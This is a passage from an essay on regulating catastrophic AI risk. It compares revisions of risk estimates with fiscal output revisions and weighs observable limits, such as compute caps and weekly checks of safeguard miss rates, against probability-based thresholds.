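Fiscal economists can measure revisions because later data contain information about the past. The crash after 2007, for example, showed that part of Ireland's earlier output had been unsustainable. Estimates for 2007 remained very uncertain, but hindsight moved all the later ones in the same direction.

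A year without a catastrophe provides almost no such information. If a regulator considers 0.06% and 0.15% equally likely to be the true annual risk, one year without a catastrophe should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only 50.02%. A hundred such years, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 52%.

Quiet years can set only a very loose upper bound on the risk. Ten of them let us reject, with 95% confidence, an annual risk above about 26%, and it would take roughly 3,000 to reject one above 0.10%. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses such bounds in the case of a particle collider, for which physicists had calculated that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million over ten years. Such a bound is not an estimate, since the true risk may be zero. The paper proposes asking whether we would be happy to proceed if we knew that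 the risk was as high as the bound. After ten quiet years of AI, we plainly would not be, since the bound would still be about 26% a year.

Even a long record without a catastrophe can mislead if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is. They avoid this bias by using the ages of planets and the relatively late formation of the Earth, and conclude that such natural catastrophes occur less than once in a billion years. Their method does not work for AI, which has no comparable history. The bias does not apply to a catastrophe that kills a million people, because many people would survive to record it.

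The 0.15% in the example must therefore come from evidence about the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Investigators might learn that more criminals had asked the model for help than expected, or that the safeguards had failed more often. Developers can also run new tests on an old model if they have kept a copy, whereas economists cannot rerun the Irish economy of 2007. Hindsight can thus improve an estimate of what a model was able to do, but it is much less useful for estimating the risk in the last step, from a capable attacker to a disaster, which may never have occurred.

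So a revision from 0.06% to 0.15% is less informative than a revision of potential output. The later figure may rest on better evidence, but nobody can confirm that it is closer to the truth. A series of small revisions could mean that the estimates are accurate or that the experts all keep making the same mistake. A safety margin based on past revisions may therefore be far too small.

### Observable limits beside the estimate

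Bruegel responded to the large revisions in Europe by proposing to drop the rules that depend on structural balances. An AI regulator could likewise limit something that outsiders can measure. Anterola and colleagues do this for one of their three risks, automated AI research, by basing its threshold on the observed rate of AI progress. They base their thresholds for the other two, cyberattacks and biological weapons, on expected harm. The 2025 survey of experts also lists the computing power used to train a model as a possible basis for a threshold, and recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

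With an observable limit, a developer cannot escape a breach by choosing a more favourable estimation method, and nobody has to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. But a developer can meet the limit while the risk rises. Ireland and Spain were far below the EU's debt limit in 2007, just before they had two of Europe's worst budget crises. Suppose a law capped the computing power used to train a model, and every year better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability. After three years, developers could build a model under the cap that would have needed eight times as much computing power when the law took effect.

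Limits on observable quantities can also take effect too late, as Chile's debt anchor does. If a regulator waits until AI progress has been twice as fast as before for a whole year, AI may have been accelerating research throughout that year. The speed of progress is also a poor measure of how much harm the resulting models could do.

A limit on a single measurable step would help more in the example, where the experts assumed that safeguards miss 20% of dangerous requests. On their estimate, the risk reaches 0.10% when the safeguards miss about 33%. A regulator could set 33% as a second limit and check the miss rate every week by sending test requests. It would have found that the true rate was 50% long before the annual review. The EU's 2024 reform similarly uses an estimate to set the spending path, but judges compliance mainly by what the government actually spends.

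But the 33% limit is only right if the estimates for the other steps are right. If there are twice as many attackers as the experts assumed, the risk reaches the limit when the safeguards miss about 17% of requests. A developer whose safeguards miss 20% would then pass every weekly check with an actual risk of 0.12%. The test requests may also be easier to block than those of a skilled attacker who has found a new method. A regulator would have to recalculate the measurable limit whenever evidence about the other steps changed, which would still require an estimate of the risk.
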